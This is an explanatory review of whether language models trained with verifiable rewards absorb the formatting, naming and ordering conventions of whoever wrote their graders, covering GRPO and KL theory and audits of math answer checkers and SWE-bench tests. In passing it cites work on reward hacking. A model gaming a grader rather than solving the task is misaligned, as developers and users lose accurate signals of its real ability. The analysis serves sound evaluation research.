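# Do models trained by reinforcement learning pick up the conventions of whoever wrote the grader?

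## What a grader's conventions are and how a model could learn them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having a program check each of its answers, then making answers that pass more likely. Developers use it for work that a machine can check easily, such as mathematics problems with a known result, code that has to pass tests, and increasingly office work like building a table in a spreadsheet. Whoever writes the checking program, whether a person or, these days, another model, usually has one particular answer at hand. If the program accepts only the format, names or ordering of that answer, it fails other correct work, and training may teach the model the author's habits along with the skill. How far this happens is an empirical question that is hard to settle, because several different effects can produce similar behavior.

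### How a task, a grader and a policy fit together

Barber and Denain interviewed people at AI laboratories and at companies that sell training tasks for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. They describe a task as a prompt, which sets an objective, plus a grader, which scores the attempt. The grader is typically a program, such as a set of unit tests (short programs that each check one behaviour), and sometimes another language model with a list of criteria. Many papers call the grader a "verifier". The model in training is called the policy. Formally, it is a probability distribution over outputs, which gives every possible answer to a prompt some chance of appearing.

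*ReSyn* (2026) describes a round of training in which the policy produces several answers to one question and the grader returns 1 for each answer it marks correct and 0 for the others. An update to the model's weights then raises the probability of the answers that scored 1 and lowers that of the rest. Some developers add a separate reward for keeping to a certain response structure. The common algorithms compare answers within the group, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score, as Barber and Denain point out. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name RLVR to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and its popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relied on a second model that had learned to predict people's preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a programmatic check.

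Suppose a mathematics prompt asks for the probability that a fair die shows an even number, and the grader holds the answer key, 1/2. To compare the model's answer with the key, the grader needs an answer extractor, which is code that finds the final answer in the model's text. This one looks for a box, which mathematical typesetting software draws around a result with the command `\boxed{}`. The policy writes eight attempts, five of them correct. Three of the five put 1/2 in a box, one puts 0.5 in a box, and one ends with the sentence "So the chance is one half." A grader that matches characters gives 1 to the three attempts with 1/2 in a box and 0 to the other five, so the update makes two correct answers less likely along with the three wrong ones.

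Coding tasks are more complicated. In SWE-bench, a set of tasks drawn from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, the model gets a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and it writes a change to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grader then runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The change counts only if every test passes. These are hidden tests, meaning that the model cannot see them while it works. SWE-bench is a benchmark for measuring models, but developers build training tasks the same way. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes tens of thousands of such tasks, each pairing a GitHub bug report with the change that resolved it and the tests that came with that change.

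### Conventions and valid alternatives

The reference solution is the code, or in mathematics the answer, that the grader's author had at hand. For a coding task taken from a project's history, it is the change that the project's own programmers made. The task requires some of what this solution contains. The rest is convention, meaning choices that the task does not force, such as a format, a name, an order or a way of building the solution. A valid alternative is an output that meets the stated task but makes different choices from the reference solution. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* that a project's history supplies one solution per task, though the task may allow many.

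Drawing the line takes judgement, and Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, offer a usable test. Picture competent developers who know the project and have read the task but have seen neither the grader's tests nor the original fix. Each writes a correct fix. Would all of these fixes pass? If a reasonable one fails, the tests demand more than the task does. Contrived fixes do not count, and neither do fixes that repair only the literal example in the bug report. It makes no difference whether most developers would have chosen as the author did, since a popular convention is still a convention. Aggarwal and Hu sort everything the tests require into what the task text settles, what existing code or established practice settles, and what stays open. Only the open requirements are conventions in the sense above. (They themselves use the word "convention" for established practice,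 so the terms cross.)

The die problem already gave an example of a format convention, where one answer puts 1/2 in a box and another gives the same value in a closing sentence. For naming, OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The bug report was a request for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which mark what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix did this with a new function, `get_annotation`, and the test file imports a function of that name, which doesn't appear in the report. A fix that gives its function another name, or needs no new function, fails at the import before the tests check any diagrams.

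When the answer is a collection, a grader may require its items in a particular order. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) build graders for programming-contest problems that by default compare a program's output with the expected output as plain text. If a problem asks for a set, "3 1 2" is as good as "1 2 3", so they have a language model write a special comparison that ignores order. Contest problems often state that any valid answer is accepted, as *CodeContests+* (2025) notes, but a grader can still reject valid answers. In an example from *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), the problem accepted any valid pair of numbers, but the grader compared the output with one stored answer. For one input, that answer contained 20250126, the date of the contest, which can't be worked out from the problem.

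Solution style is harder to define. One task that Aggarwal and Hu examine comes from the website framework Django. The username field of a login form had lost its length limit in the page's HTML, and the bug report asked for the limit to be restored. The test checks an internal attribute rather than the page, and it requires the whole number 255, so a fix that stores the text '255' fails although it produces identical HTML. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for cloud-configuration code, includes a review step to find tests like this, which enforce one way of building a solution when others meet the same requirements.

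A grader produces a false negative when it marks a correct output wrong, and a false positive when it passes an incorrect one. Gupta and Joshi write $r^*$ for the reward the designer intends and $\tilde r$ for the reward the grader gives, so the false negative rate is $P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$ and the false positive rate is $P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0)$. *CodeHacker* (2026), which searches for flaws in contest graders, uses a narrower description of a false negative that fits conventions exactly: the checker rejects a valid output that differs from the standard one.

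Not every false negative comes from a convention, though. The answer key may be wrong, or a test may fail because of the machine's Python version. When a convention is the cause, the error depends on a property of the response, such as where the answer appears or what a function is named. Gupta and Joshi, following Egashira and colleagues, call such errors systematic, and contrast them with random errors, which affect correct answers regardless of how they look. A policy can learn to avoid systematic errors but not random ones.

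### What the prompt states and what it leaves out

A model that learns to follow a format stated in the prompt is learning to do what the user asks, and this should not be counted as an effect of the grader's quirks. For its mathematics benchmarks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a prompt that ends with the request to "put your final answer within `\boxed{}`". If the die problem included that line, a model that answered in a sentence instead of the box would be ignoring an instruction. An answer of 0.5 instead of 1/2 would still be valid, because the prompt doesn't mention decimals. Similarly, the prompt for a travel-planning task in *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists the exact fields that the itinerary has to contain.

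*Relic* (2026) turns this into a rule for benchmark design: a benchmark may hide its test cases but should publish its requirements. If a task requires a program to handle valid files in JSON, a common data format, then a JSON file the model has never seen is a fair test. But if the task is to write an error log, it is unfair for the grader to accept only one exact, unpublished line of text. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a task with this problem. Its hidden test checks for a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature is being phased out, although the bug report doesn't include that requirement. The warning must also match the exact wording that the project's programmers settled on in a discussion the model cannot read.

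*Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a set of coding tasks in several languages, allows its tests to check things the prompt leaves out, as long as a solver can infer them from the instruction, the input data or local common knowledge. For instance, Czech typography has a fixed list of places that call for a non-breaking space, so a few examples in the prompt are enough for a solver to infer the rest.

Aggarwal and Hu write that a model can meet a requirement that really is open by guessing it, inferring it from the repository or recalling it from training data. OpenAI gives an example of recall. On a Django task whose tests need a parameter named `edit_only`, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, a detail from the project's release notes. Reinforcement learning adds another route, since a policy could learn a convention from the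 scores alone, over many tasks, without any prompt stating it. But this route works well only for conventions that recur. The name `get_annotation` helps with one bug in one project, while a habit of boxing answers or printing lists in ascending order could earn reward on thousands of tasks.

### Why the grader's author matters

Whether a convention recurs depends a good deal on who writes the graders. In SWE-bench-style tasks the tests come from the original fix, and Aggarwal and Hu observe that most of them served to confirm that this one fix works, not to accept every fix that works. The programmers who wrote the tests were maintaining their own project and had no reason to think about how a stranger might solve the problem. But programmers across many projects leave different quirks, and it isn't obvious that a policy could pick up any single habit from the mixture.

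That changes when one language model writes graders in bulk. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes an agent (a model that acts through software tools) that proposes a task, a solution and a verification function, then revises the solution or the function until the solution passes. This process produced thousands of tasks with graders. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), one model writes the instruction, the reference solution and the tests jointly, and a task enters the training pool only if its reference solution gets full reward. The prompt forbids hidden test requirements, but the check shows only that the grader accepts a solution written by the same model, so a grader that rejected every other solution would also pass.

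*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) divides the work among several agents. One decides what to evaluate, another writes the test code and the task description, several more attempt the task, and an inspection agent looks for mismatches between the description and the points being evaluated. This addresses the problem more directly. Its weakness is probably shared habits. If all these agents run on the same model, the solving agents may make the same default choices as the writing agent, and the inspection agent may not flag them.

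If the policy is closely related to the model that wrote the graders, it already tends to make the accepted choices, so training has less to change. Reinforcement learning would then probably strengthen an existing habit more than introduce a new one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* kept only the synthetic tasks that the model solved at least once in a hundred attempts. This filter removes tasks whose conventions the model never follows and keeps those where it follows them occasionally, so that the scores can separate the accepted form from the rest.

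### Four claims to keep apart

The suspicion that models learn their graders' conventions bundles together four claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Graders reject valid alternatives. This is a claim about graders alone, and anyone can check it by running correct work in other forms through them.
2. Training shifts the policy toward the accepted forms. To see this one has to compare the model before and after training, and to count forms among its correct answers, since a model that merely makes fewer mistakes will also score better.
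3. The shift persists where the grader is absent or the user asks for something else. Here the evidence has to come from prompts unlike those in training.
4. The grader causes the shift, and not reinforcement learning in general.

None of these follows from the one before it. A grader may reject forms that the policy never produces, so training has nothing to suppress. A policy may learn to box its answers under one prompt and still write ordinary sentences everywhere else, so no user would notice. But a user who asks for a plain sentence and gets a boxed answer has a real complaint.

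The causal claim is the hardest to establish, because a model's outputs can become less varied for reasons unrelated to a strict grader. In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few forms even though others are equally good. A model that used to solve a certain problem sometimes by algebra and sometimes by counting, but now always uses algebra, has undergone mode collapse even if the grader would have given both methods full marks. Showing that the grader caused a shift therefore requires two training runs that start from the same model, use the same tasks, and differ only in which forms the grader accepts.

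## Theory: how a reward update treats a correct answer in an unexpected form

In the die problem, a grader that matched characters made two correct answers less likely, along with the wrong ones. The size of each update and the combined effect of thousands of them depend on the formula that turns grades into updates. Most theoretical work on RLVR studies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO scores each answer against the others sampled for the same prompt.

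### One update under two graders

GRPO gives each answer in a group an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, write it (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, in proportion to its size.

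Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the die problem. Four put 1/2 in a box, three give 1/2 in plain text, and one is wrong. A grader that accepts only boxed answers gives four rewards of 1 and four of 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The boxed answers get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. The update penalizes each correct text answer as much as the wrong one, so the three text answers together receive three times the penalty of the wrong answer.

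A fair grader gives seven rewards of 1 and one of 0. The mean is then 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each correct answer gets +0.38 and only the wrong one gets a negative value, −2.65. Some developers skip the division by $\sigma_r$, which changes the sizes (+0.5 and −0.5 under the strict grader, +0.125 and −0.875 under the fair one) but not the signs.

This arithmetic treats every answer separately, but in a neural network all answers share parameters. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, calculate that an update on answer $j$ changes the log-probability of answer $i$ by roughly $\eta A_j U_i^\top U_j$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $U$ is the gradient of an answer's log-probability, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. They tested this on correct solutions by Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to a set of mathematics problems.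 Pairs of solutions that used the same method mostly raised each other's probability, while pairs that used different methods had weak or opposing effects.

A boxed answer and a text answer often contain the same working and differ only in the last line. If one is rewarded and the other penalized, the opposing updates probably cancel over much of the working and mainly affect the ending. If so, training can change the format easily. A grader that rejects a whole solution method has a more serious effect because it penalizes the reasoning itself.

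### Where repeated updates would settle

Many training recipes include a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the model it started from. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Training then maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, restate a known result about the policy that does this best:

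$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of output $y$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward.

As a second example, suppose a policy starts with 30% correct boxed answers, 50% correct text answers and 20% wrong answers, that $\beta$ is 0.25, and that training reaches the optimum. Training then multiplies the probability of an accepted output relative to a rejected one by $e^4$, about 55.

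| Output | Start | Strict grader | Fair grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, boxed | 30% | 96% | 37% |
| Correct, plain text | 50% | 3% | 62% |
| Wrong | 20% | 1% | 0.5% |

Under the fair grader, the two correct forms keep their original ratio of 3 to 5. The strict grader nearly eliminates the form that was originally more common. Yet about 99% of the outputs are correct in both cases, so the two policies would have nearly the same measured true accuracy.

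*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every output that the starting model did. GX-Chen and colleagues claim nearly the opposite in their title. Both rely on the same formula, and they differ mostly on what counts as collapse. A nonzero probability can be too small to matter. GX-Chen and colleagues describe $\beta = 0.001$ as a commonly used value, at which a reward difference of only 0.1 makes one output about $10^{43}$ times likelier than another with the same starting probability. But when two correct outputs earn equal rewards, the formula preserves the ratio of their starting probabilities whatever $\beta$ is, so the optimal policy favors one over the other only if the starting model already did.

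A grader can produce this effect without failing text answers outright. By the same formula, a boxing bonus of $\beta \ln(5/3)$ makes the two forms equally common. That is about 0.13 when $\beta$ is 0.25 and about 0.0005 when $\beta$ is 0.001. A small separate reward for response structure, which some developers add, could therefore determine on its own which form is more common.

GRPO converges to a somewhat different policy than the formula predicts. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) shows that, for very large groups and without the usual limits on the size of an update, the advantage replaces the raw reward in the exponent. Rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the gap between accepted and rejected outputs and makes the strict grader's effect stronger than in the table. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) likewise finds that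 the penalty's effective weight falls as the policy concentrates on a single output. GX-Chen and colleagues add that GRPO may in practice estimate the divergence in the reverse order, from the starting model to the policy. Under their formula for that case, the strict grader's result is less extreme, at about 84% boxed, 11% text and 5% wrong. In all these versions, the optimum preserves the ratio of the correct forms if the grader is fair but not if it is strict.

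### One author against many

The calculation so far assumes a single grader, but a training set contains thousands, and their authors may prefer different forms. As a third illustration, let a share $q$ of the graders accept only form A and the rest only form B, although both forms are correct. Suppose also that nothing in a task shows which kind of grader it has. The policy must then use A at the same rate everywhere, and A earns $q$ on average while B earns $1-q$. The KL-penalized optimum multiplies the starting odds of A over B by

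$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2q-1}{\beta}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, this factor is 1 when $q$ is 0.5, about 2.2 when $q$ is 0.6, and about 24.5 when $q$ is 0.9. For a single author with a fixed habit, $q$ is 1 and the factor is about 55. When many authors have habits that cancel out, the policy does not change. This is the main reason to worry more about one model writing graders in bulk than about thousands of programmers writing them.

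Having several authors, however, protects less than one might hope. At $\beta = 0.05$, a 60% majority has the same effect as a sole author at $\beta = 0.25$. With no penalty, a policy earns the most reward by always using the majority's form, however small the majority. If 60% of graders want A, a policy that writes A 60% of the time passes 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), while one that always writes A passes 60% of the time.

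Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found that small models gave up this kind of hedging during reinforcement learning. In one of their text puzzles, a key opens a chest four times out of five, but in a few games the lock has changed and only a second tool works. A failed key produces the same message either way, so the player cannot tell which rule applies, much as a policy cannot tell which grader it faces. After two failures, the chance that the lock has changed is 57%. The models gave the second tool 56% of their probability before training and 77% afterwards. After one failure, when the chance is only 21%, the second tool's share fell from 22% to 10%. Training moved the models from matching the odds toward choosing the tool more likely to work.

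If some graders accept both forms, the exponent becomes the share that accepts only A minus the share that accepts only B, divided by $\beta$. One strict author among nine who accept both forms therefore still tilts the policy toward the strict author's form. The direction of the tilt depends on which form graders reject more often, which the overall rejection rate for correct answers does not show.

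The assumption that tasks give no clue is strong. A repository's existing code or the wording of a prompt may reveal which form the grader accepts, and the policy can then learn to write A in some tasks and B in others. It would still have learned its graders' conventions, but it would not use the same form in every task.

### Forms that the policy hardly ever writes

The analysis above assumes that at least one sampled answer has the accepted form. If none of the eight does, a strict grader gives them all zero, so the group provides no learning signal and the rejected forms are not suppressed. If the policy writes the accepted form correctly 1% of the time, a group of eight contains at least one such answer with probability $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 7.7%. When exactly one answer is accepted, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each, so a rare success has a large effect on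 the update.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured how many successes a run needs. They controlled how often their puzzle models saw a player switch to the second tool before reinforcement learning began. For each starting model, they then calculated the expected number of groups, over the whole run, in which at least one attempt would switch at the right time and win. Across 400 runs, this number predicted which ones learned to switch. A run had an even chance of learning to switch with about 35 such groups, a one in ten chance with about 10, and a nine in ten chance with about 80.

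The total number of attempts was a poor predictor of whether a run learned to switch. With the same total, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch when each group held 4 attempts, but only 1 of 10 did when each held 256, because once a group has one winning attempt, further winners add little. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of large-group runs that learned to switch from 1 of 10 to 10 of 10.

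Runs also tended to learn everything or nothing. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch for all nine test rules, 138 for none and 19 for some. In one run, the policy never tried the second tool on one of the rules during training, yet the probability of using it on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. In runs that didn't learn to switch, the rare action usually became rarer because the familiar one kept earning rewards.

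If conventions behave like these tool choices, a recurring one such as boxing can build up successes across thousands of tasks and then spread to tasks where the policy never produced it. At a 1% starting rate and in groups of eight, 35 successful groups would take around 450 groups, which is a small training run. The figure of 35 is only a rough guide, though, because the models had at most 85 million parameters and the world was artificial. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also found that a KL penalty, or dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, raised the number of successful groups needed by about half, while a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it.

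### Why variety can shrink under a fair grader

With the fair grader in the table, the 3:5 ratio is preserved at the optimum. But training has to reach that optimum through sampled updates, and these can make one correct form displace another even when the grader scores both the same.

Lochab and colleagues start from the objective, which, without a KL penalty, depends only on the total probability of correct outputs. A policy that always boxes its answer, one that never does and any mixture of the two score the same if they are equally accurate. Which of them training produces therefore depends on the sampling process.

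Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how sampling makes that choice. They consider a policy with one adjustable score per output and exact gradient ascent on the average reward. For outputs $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $p$ is an output's probability and $a$ is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Each output's push is multiplied by its own probability, because the policy samples common outputs more often. Two correct forms with equal rewards therefore do not get equal pushes, and the commoner one pulls ahead.

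With the starting shares from the table and a fair grader, every correct answer has $a = 0.2$, so the log-odds of text over boxed grow at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.2 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. Under the strict grader, $a$ is 0.7 for boxed answers and −0.3 for text, so the log-odds of boxed over text grow at a rate of $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.36$. The log-odds initially change nine times as fast under the strict grader, and in the opposite direction.

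Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, obtain a similar flow for GRPO and conclude that the correct form with the largest initial share eventually takes all the probability. From the same starting point, though, under their equations text grows only from 62.5% to about 79% of the correct answers by the time wrong answers have fallen from 20% to 1%. The drift slows as mistakes disappear, because the advantages are all zero in a group where every answer passes. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, which holds for their idealized process given unlimited time, but a real run may stop well before then.

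Chance also affects which correct form a model comes to favor. In a toy environment with three correct outputs that started equally likely, Lochab and colleagues found that GRPO amplified whichever one happened to appear most often in the first samples, so the output it ended up favoring was arbitrary. Once a form's probability falls well below one over the group size, the form rarely appears in a group, so it receives almost no reinforcement and is unlikely to recover. Rad and colleagues compare these random swings to genetic drift in small populations. The size of the swings is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

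Other work suggests that treating each prompt separately understates the problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that, with few attempts per question, most updates go to questions the model can already solve given enough tries, where they add little ability but keep concentrating probability on the outputs it samples most often. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the loss of variety on solved questions spreads to unsolved ones.

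A KL penalty should in principle restrain the drift, because when rewards are equal, the optimum is unique and keeps the starting ratio. But Sinha and colleagues argue that the penalty only opposes the pressure and needs careful tuning. Huang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of training, that a fixed penalty cannot prevent concentration once the gap in effective reward between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to $\beta$. They also prove that GRPO and two related methods concentrate on one strategy with high probability, but this result depends on particular relations between learning rate and answer length. Lochab and colleagues and Rad and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their experiments, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues do so by default, so the table's fair column is a best case for runs like these.

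The two mechanisms differ most clearly in which form they favour. Drift under a fair grader favours the form that was most common at the start, or a random one if several were about equally common, whereas a strict grader favours the form it accepts, even when that form began in the minority. The two predictions differ only when the accepted form starts out less common than another. They probably agree when the policy and the grader's author are closely related models, so a shift toward the accepted form is then weak evidence of which mechanism caused it.

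### Random errors and errors tied to form

Much of the theory of imperfect graders reaches a reassuring conclusion, because it assumes that errors are random. Rad and colleagues summarize a grader by a single number,

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

the rate at which it accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. As long as $J$ is positive, their equations drive wrong answers toward zero, and noise changes only how long this takes. They tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping the grades at random. The share of validation problems solved at the first attempt rose from 12.8% to 20.8% with clean grades, and to 16.0% when the grader rejected 70% of correct programs. When $J$ was slightly negative it fell to 0.16%. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would catch up, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge.

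The box-only grader violates the assumption behind this. On the starting policy from the table, it rejects 50 of every 80 correct answers, a false negative rate of 62.5%, and accepts no wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.375. If a grader had the same error rates but rejected correct answers at random, boxed and text answers would both earn 0.375 on average, and the KL-penalized optimum would be about 36% boxed, 59% text and 5% wrong. Learning would be weaker, but the ratio of boxed to text answers would stay the same. The box-only grader has the same $J$ but leads to 96%, 3% and 1%, so error rates alone don't determine what the policy ends up writing.

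Methods that correct for random grading errors have the same problem. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, estimate how often a grader errs and rescale its rewards to compensate. In the example, the rescaled reward would be about 2.67 for a boxed answer and 0 for everything else, so a correct text answer would still get the same reward as a wrong one. Cai and colleagues state that errors that depend on an answer's content violate their assumptions and leave some bias. They also report that the corrections still worked in tests with such errors, but they judged this by accuracy, which can stay high while the form of the answers changes.

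*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) adds that random grading errors keep a constant rate throughout training, while the rate of systematic errors, such as those tied to form, can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid them. In experiments with planted errors, a model stopped using a format that the grader rejected and then caught up in accuracy.

In the example, the strict grader's false negative rate falls from 62.5% on the starting policy to about 3% at the optimum, although the grader has not changed. An audit that samples answers from a model already trained against a grader can therefore find very few wrongful rejections, because the model has mostly stopped writing answers that the grader would reject.

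## Audits of graders: how often correct work is rejected for its form

The result of an audit depends on whose answers the auditors feed in, because a policy can learn to avoid the forms its grader rejects. Some auditors collect answers from models and have people or a stronger model label them. Others construct correct answers by rewriting the answer key or the reference solution. Model answers give a rejection rate closer to the one in a training run, while constructed answers make it easier to see which feature caused the rejection.

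### Answer checkers for mathematics

In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that rule-based answer checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers. They report that at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct (a precision of at least 0.99), but that the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average (an average recall between 0.86 and 0.93).

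Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They had several models answer 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets made for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with the key, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. They then ran one strong open model's answers through three popular checkers. Because GPT-4o compared answers with the key instead of solving the problems itself, a mistake in the key could not show up as a false negative, so nearly all the false negatives probably come from how or where the model wrote its answer. According to Huang and colleagues, hand-written rules tend to miss equivalences such as 0.5π and 90°, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

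Recall varies a lot with the material. It dropped to 0.78 on Skywork-OR1, a demanding dataset. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, Huang and colleagues found recall below 0.6, and Gupta and Joshi put it between 0.35 and 0.58. A checker in Gupta and Joshi's range rejects 42% to 65% of correct answers.

Checkers also wrongly rejected stronger models' answers more often. Hugging Face's checker had an average recall of 0.92 on two models that reason at length, lower than on weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that only strong models solve the problems with complicated answers, and checkers misread complicated answers more often. If they are right, a policy that improves during training may run into new wrongful rejections even as it learns to avoid the old ones.

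A smaller audit supplies a case that one can work by hand. Cai and colleagues tested a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a common set of 500 competition problems, and found 52 false negatives and no false positives. For one problem the key was 448/15625 and the model answered 0.028672. Since 15625 is $5^6$, multiplying top and bottom by $2^6 = 64$ turns the denominator into a million:

$$\frac{448}{15625} = \frac{448 \times 64}{15625 \times 64} = \frac{28672}{1000000} = 0.028672$$

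The checker rejected the decimal even though it is exact. The 52 cases are 10.4% of the 500 answers, the rate Gupta and Joshi quote. If some of the 500 answers were actually wrong, the checker rejected more than 10.4% of the correct ones.

A grader that converted both answers to numbers would catch this case, but its author would have to decide how much rounding to allow. An answer of 0.0287 differs from the key by about 0.1%. Whether it counts as correct depends on whether the problem requires an exact value, which many problems don't specify.

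A much larger figure often appears next to these. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit from the work on TinyV, a small grading model, which found that 38.5% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were correct. This is a share of rejections, not of correct answers, so it can be high even when the checker accepts most correct answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, and the checker rejects 15% of those correct answers and all 20 wrong ones. It then rejects 32 answers, 12 of them wrongly, so 37.5% of its rejections are mistakes although its recall is 0.85.

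### Which rewrites fail

Rates like these don't show which forms cause correct answers to be rejected. To find out, Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrites the answer key itself. Many of the 43 transformations preserve the meaning by construction, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, so a rejection is certainly an error and no labeling is needed. Xin applied the transformations to 4,990 answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two are settings of the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, a third compares strings after normalizing them, and the fourth is a cascade that compares text, then numbers, then algebra.

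| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50%) |
| Cascade | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

The checkers' scores are not strictly comparable, because Xin tested each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it claims to handle, and the number of rewrites per checker ranges from about 23,000 to 31,000. The cascade's failures also differ from the others'. It never called a correct answer wrong, but it sometimes crashed or could not read the answer, which would presumably earn no reward in a training run either. Xin writes that the ordering holds without the synthetic answers, but in the figures for that case the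 cascade scores 88.3% and the string normalizer 87.8%, so the top two swap places. The gap between the best and worst checkers also shrinks from 41 points to 31.

The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. The setting therefore affects which correct answers earn reward, even if the developer never looks at it.

Most of the failures are trivial. Math-Verify's default setting could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. A policy trained on that checker might learn to leave out the full stop, which no user would mind. Other failures involve choices that a reader would notice. The string normalizer rejected 25.4% of the rewrites between fractions and decimals and 35.1% of those involving square roots. Math-Verify's default setting accepted nearly every unreduced fraction but rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets. One checker could therefore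 push a policy to write decimals as fractions while another would not.

Xin reports separately on forms that a checker's makers never said it could read. Acceptance of boxed answers, for example, ranged from 0% to 75.1%. Xin does not count these rejections as errors, since a developer may use another program to take the answer out of its box, but without that program a rejected answer still scores 0.

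A more permissive grader can also accept wrong answers, as the cascade did. It allows a relative difference of 0.01% between numbers, so it accepted 10,001 when the key was 10,000, and every such off-by-one answer for larger keys. It accepted none for keys below 10,000.

Xin acknowledges that models do not produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages in the table are not rejection rates for real answers. Real rejections also cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a second study by Xin, with eight attempts per problem, in which checker failures had an intraclass correlation of 0.53. A value of 0 would mean that failures were independent across the eight attempts, and 1 would mean that all eight always had the same outcome. The difficulty of the problem may account for part of the correlation. Clustering matters for training because GRPO learns nothing from a problem when the model writes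 the same rejected form in all eight attempts.

### Tests that programmers wrote

For code, the best-known audits concern benchmarks. In 2024, engineers screened 1,699 candidate tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions, with three reviewers per task, and OpenAI selected 500 of them to form SWE-bench Verified. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

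The auditors found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced a particular implementation, as in the pylint task whose tests import `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description leaves out, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems. Only the 35.5% is clearly about form. In one task with missing functionality, from the Python algebra library SymPy, the original change fixed three separate bugs in one function, but the description covers only one. A model that fixes just that bug fails because it left the other two in place, not because of how it wrote the fix.

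The 35.5% corresponds to 49 tasks, or about 10% of the benchmark. This rate shouldn't be extended to the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit, because the audit covered tasks that o3 often fails, and unfair tests are one cause of such failures. But o3's success on the other tasks doesn't prove that their tests are fair. A test may require one particular name and cause no failures because the model happens to choose it. Auditors who start from failures will miss such tests, even though these are the cases in which the model already shares the test author's habits.

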